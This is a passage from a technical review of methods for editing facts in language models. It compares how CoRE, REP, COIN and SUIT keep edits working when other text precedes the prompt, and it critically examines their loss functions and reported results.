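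Repeating the patching and ablation experiments with these sentences could separate the two sources. One version would block the final token's attention to the prefix, and another its attention to the subject. A further test would put the iPhone question before a prompt about Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft. If the same heads promoted "Apple" just as strongly there, they would probably be taking it from the prefix. These experiments should include edits that survive the sentence as well as those that fail, since Xie and colleagues studied only failures and could not show what differs between them.

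## Editing methods trained to withstand context

Researchers have built several editors meant to withstand context. Each one changes a different part of the editing process, so the failures it fixes are evidence about what caused them. For example, if an edit fails after a prefix because the prefix changes the key, an editor that allows for changed keys should produce edits that still work after more prefixes.

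### CoRE and sentences about the fact

Park and colleagues developed CoRE (Context Robust Editing) together with CHED. It is MEMIT with two changes.

One approach is to change the text placed before the prompt when computing the edit. MEMIT uses text that starts with words such as "Therefore" or "Because" and has little to do with the fact. CoRE uses 15 sentences, with five built from the subject, five from the original answer and five from the new answer. For the Tim Cook edit, some would mention Apple and others Amazon. CoRE averages the key over these sentences and looks for a value that makes the model produce "Amazon" after all of them.

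The other change adds a penalty to the objective that MEMIT minimises when it looks for that value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{1 \le i<j \le N}\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\|^2$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ when prefix $i$ comes first, $N$ is the number of prefixes, $L$ is the number of layers covered, $D$ is the length of a hidden state, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the hidden states for the same fact differ across prefixes. MEMIT's edits push these states apart, especially in the later layers, and the penalty keeps them much closer.

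Park and colleagues tested the new sentences alone and then with the penalty. The table gives success rates in percent after 1,000 edits, under the 50-token rule.

| Model | Method | No prefix | Original-related sentence | Original answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | MEMIT | 90.9 | 72.7 | 46.4 |
| | New sentences | 92.7 | 80.1 | 49.8 |
| | New sentences and penalty | 92.4 | 83.1 | 55.4 |
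| Mistral | MEMIT | 86.5 | 71.0 | 50.5 |
| | New sentences | 86.6 | 74.2 | 58.8 |
| | New sentences and penalty | 88.3 | 79.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 92.8 | 69.3 | 48.9 |
| | New sentences | 94.3 | 76.0 | 54.3 |
| | New sentences and penalty | 93.8 | 76.7 | 59.0 |

When original-related sentences precede the prompt, the new sentences account for 7.4 of the 10.4 points gained on Llama 3. The penalty contributes more on Mistral, 5.6 of 8.8 points, and almost nothing on GPT-J. Park and colleagues chose the penalty's strength from results without prefixes, so they did not tune it to CHED. But the value they chose for GPT-J was 200 times smaller than for Llama 3, which may be why the penalty did so little there.

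The new sentences may help for reasons other than their topic. They may also differ from MEMIT's prefixes in length and number, and Park and colleagues report no test with 15 unrelated sentences. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary context can also help edits in models that use the text on both sides of a gap. In LLaDA-8B, success on paraphrased prompts was 38.2 percent when the editor used no added text, 49.4 percent with prefixes, and 67.9 percent with text on both sides. These results don't measure whether the edits withstand distracting text.

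#### What the penalty can and cannot change

On Llama 3, the penalty adds 3.0 points after original-related sentences and 5.6 when the sentence names the original answer. If CoRE used the same sentences with and without the penalty, these gains must come from a different correction and from how later layers handle it, not from a better match between keys. CoRE edits only layer 3 of this model, and the keys that enter layer 3 come from layers the edit doesn't change. MEMIT's update multiplies the value changes by a factor that depends only on keys, and the penalty affects only the value changes. Given the same sentences, a prefix therefore retrieves the same share of each fact's correction with or without the penalty.

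This is compatible with the associative-memory account, in which an edit with a larger effect survives a worse match. CoRE's edits do seem to be stronger in general, since they helped even when the text was unrelated to the fact. After a random sentence, the new answer's average probability was 78.0 percent with MEMIT and 92.1 percent with CoRE. After an original-related sentence, it was 70.6 percent with MEMIT and 89.7 percent with CoRE. CoRE thus narrowed the gap between random and related text from 7.4 points to 2.4.

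CoRE mostly prevents early failures. When Park and colleagues checked only the first 10 tokens, CoRE cut the failure rate after original-related sentences from 13.5 to 6.2 percent. Failures that appeared only between the tenth and fiftieth tokens fell less, from 13.8 to 10.7 percentage points, and some of these were harmless.

CoRE computes each edit over five sentences that name the original answer, yet 44.6 percent of its edits on Llama 3 still fail after sentences of this kind. A mismatched key is a poor explanation, since the average key already includes keys read after similar sentences. Copying from the prompt and harmless later mentions seem more likely, because neither requires the key to change.

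Park and colleagues attribute CoRE's robustness to attention, but their figures don't support this well. In plain text, an entity related to the original fact received the most attention in 57.8 percent of cases with CoRE, compared with 59.1 percent with MEMIT. This 1.3-point difference is small compared with a 10-point gain in success.

CoRE does little more harm to a model than MEMIT does. On Llama 3, it answered correctly about other subjects 34.8 percent of the time, against 34.7 for MEMIT, and scored 47.6 on general ability, against 47.1. On Mistral, both scores were slightly lower than MEMIT's. But the unedited Llama 3 scored 48.1 percent on other subjects, so CoRE damages that knowledge about as much as MEMIT does. On GPT-J, PMET did as well as CoRE after original-related sentences, scoring 76.6 percent without any special training.

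### REP and keys that have moved

REP (Robust Edit Pathway), which Yan and colleagues propose, is a more direct test of the key-shift account because it changes the key itself. It puts a small trained module, an adapter, between the key and the edited matrix:

$$\hat{k} = g(k)\,f(k) + k$$

The function $f$ produces a change to the key, and the gate $g$ decides for each token whether to apply it. When the gate stays closed, the key passes through untouched, which protects other facts. The adapter learns by minimising

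$$\mathcal{L} = -\left|\left(\frac{\hat{k}_s}{\|\hat{k}_s\|}\right)^{T} C^{-1}k_*\right| + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{k}_*, k_*)$$

$k_s$ is a key for the same subject under another wording or in another context. The first term pulls $k_s$ toward the edited key $k_*$. Yan and colleagues scale $k_s$ to unit length because the adapter otherwise raised the similarity just by lengthening it. The second term, a mean squared error with weight $\alpha$, keeps the edited key where it was. The adapter is not trained on the new answer, so if an edit starts working again, it is probably because the key matches better.

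The table shows success rates in percent without and with REP, for single edits to Llama-2-7B. The adapter was trained on the "seen" cases but not the "unseen" ones. The long text is 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia articles.

| Editor | Rephrased subject, seen | Rephrased subject, unseen | Long text, seen | Long text, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 | 89.8 → 91.7 | 89.8 → 91.3 |
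| MEMIT | 73.3 → 89.9 | 73.4 → 84.4 | 92.3 → 93.6 | 94.3 → 94.2 |
| EMMET | 59.7 → 94.4 | 60.9 → 82.9 | 83.7 → 88.4 | 83.0 → 88.6 |

Moving the key back repairs many of the failures on rephrased subjects, including some on wordings absent from the adapter's training data. This is strong evidence that mismatched keys cause edits to fail when the subject is rephrased.

The evidence for REP is much weaker on long text. With REP, ROME gains only 1.9 points on the seen cases, partly because it had only 10.2 points to recover. But REP also removes a smaller share of the failures after long text than on rephrased subjects, about 19 percent compared with 69 percent for ROME, and 29 percent compared with 86 percent for EMMET.

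Many long-text failures may start after the edited layer, where REP can't repair them, for instance because the extra tokens draw attention away from the subject. Alternatively, the adapter may have failed to restore the keys in these cases, perhaps because the gate stayed closed. The main results can't distinguish between these explanations because they give success rates but not key similarity with the adapter in place. If that similarity were near 1 in the remaining failures, it would be evidence against the key-shift account for long prefixes.

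A better test would run REP on CHED's sentences or on related encyclopedia passages, where edits fail more often. REP would also need to work for many edits at once, but Yan and colleagues tested it on one fact at a time. In those tests, adding REP to ROME slightly lowered the share of other facts left intact, from 96.1 to 94.6 percent. Raising the gate's threshold or the weight $\alpha$ protects other facts better, but at high settings the edits become less robust.

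### COIN and edits that need their context

An edit can also fail when the text that preceded the fact in training is missing. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* studied this problem in models trained on a whole passage by ordinary next-word prediction. If the passage first gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and later says that he won the 2022 World Cup, the model may learn to recall the win only when the earlier sentence is present. The paper proposed COIN (COntext-INdependent editing) to reduce this reliance.

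With plain fine-tuning, a score for word overlap with the right answer was 41.8 percent lower on questions about facts after the sixth in a passage than on questions about the first. When the researchers restored the original preceding text, the probability of the right answer almost recovered. They made sure this text didn't contain the answer, so the model couldn't copy it, but clues in the text could still explain some of the recovery. Running the same test on an unedited model would help measure how much.

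The researchers also prove, for a simplified transformer, that one step of training can produce this dependence. Almost all the attention goes to two tokens, one relevant to the fact and one that happens to be nearby, and the training step ties the new answer to the combination of the two. The new answer ranks first when both are present, but if the nearby token is missing, something the model already associated with the relevant token ranks higher. The proof covers only a single step and two tokens, so it doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

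Two simple remedies didn't work. Training on separate sentences helped slightly with later facts but hurt earlier ones, possibly because pronouns were separated from the names they referred to. Training on paraphrases lowered scores throughout the passage.

COIN instead trains the model to make the same prediction from the last few tokens as from the whole preceding text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-m+1},\dots,x_t)\big)$$

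The passage has $T$ tokens, and the short window holds $m$ of them, or fewer near the start of the passage. A separate term limits changes to the layer's outputs on general text. COIN reduced the decline from 41.8 to 22.9 percent, a relative reduction of 45.2 percent. Some decline may remain because a fixed window is too short for some facts. Both terms contribute to COIN's scores on Llama 3. In one set of questions, removing the alignment term did the most harm, lowering the overlap score from 60.2 to 51.8, about the level of plain fine-tuning. In two other sets, removing the term that protects general text did somewhat more harm.

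Recall in COIN's results, as with the corrected ROME edits that worked only after a prefix, depended on how closely the test matched the conditions of the edit. These results don't support the key-shift account specifically, because COIN's training doesn't write a single key and value. COIN might also help against distracting prefixes, since it makes predictions depend less on distant text. But its training applies this only to the edited passage, and the main tests don't include distracting text.

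### SUIT's scores on CHED

In a later comparison on CHED, SUIT outperformed MEMIT and AlphaEdit with every kind of preceding sentence, although it doesn't use distracting sentences to compute its edits. Park and colleagues designed SUIT mainly to keep edits from changing other facts. It removes from each edited key the directions that the keys of 10,000 entities share most strongly, and it limits the change in the hidden state to two directions, one for the old answer and one for the new.

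| Editor | Subject named | Original named | New named | Subject-related | Original-related | New-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 75.4 | 73.6 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 70.4 | 75.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 92.7 | 88.6 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| SUIT | 95.7 | 92.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 93.4 |

These percentages can't be compared with CoRE's because the two sets of experiments were set up differently. MEMIT scores 73.6 percent here after sentences naming the original answer, but 46.4 percent in the CoRE experiments. The comparison did not include CoRE, so it's unclear which of the two withstands context better.

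The scoring probably explains much of the gap. The paper doesn't state which rule it used for CHED, but both of its rules for CounterFact ignore whatever the model writes after the answer. Naming the original answer does far more harm than mentioning a related entity under CoRE's 50-token rule, but no more harm in this table. This suggests that in many of the CoRE failures, the model mentioned the original answer later in its output. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

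Without a stated rule for what counts as success, it is also hard to tell whether SUIT resists prefixes or just starts from a higher score. If the new answer had to be the model's top choice, MEMIT scored 76.2 and SUIT 99.7 on Llama 3 without a prefix. Adding an original-related sentence lowered those scores by 5.8 and 8.5 points, which would make SUIT slightly less robust than MEMIT. If the new answer only had to be more probable than the original, the scores started at 90.8 and 100 and fell by 20.4 and 8.8 points, which would make SUIT more robust.

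SUIT's advantage in protecting other facts is clearer, and most of it comes from the change to the key. With that change alone, SUIT preserved 74.7 percent of neighbouring facts after 1,000 edits to Llama 3, about as many as with both changes. With only the change to the value, it preserved 44.6 percent, and MEMIT preserved 28.2 percent. With both changes, the edited model averaged 63.0 on six general language tests, close to the unedited model's 63.4. These tests are a rough guide, however, since MEMIT's edits raised Qwen2.5's score from 28.9 to 34.8.

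More edits weaken the advantage considerably. After 5,000 edits, SUIT produced the new answer on 95.8 percent of bare prompts but only 58.2 percent of paraphrased ones, and it preserved 19.5 percent of neighbouring facts, compared with 12.8 percent for AlphaEdit. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, Anand found that only 1,000 sequential edits with AlphaEdit reduced performance on the MMLU exam to chance. A high CHED score for one model and one number of edits is therefore weak evidence that an editor will stay usable with other models or numbers of edits.
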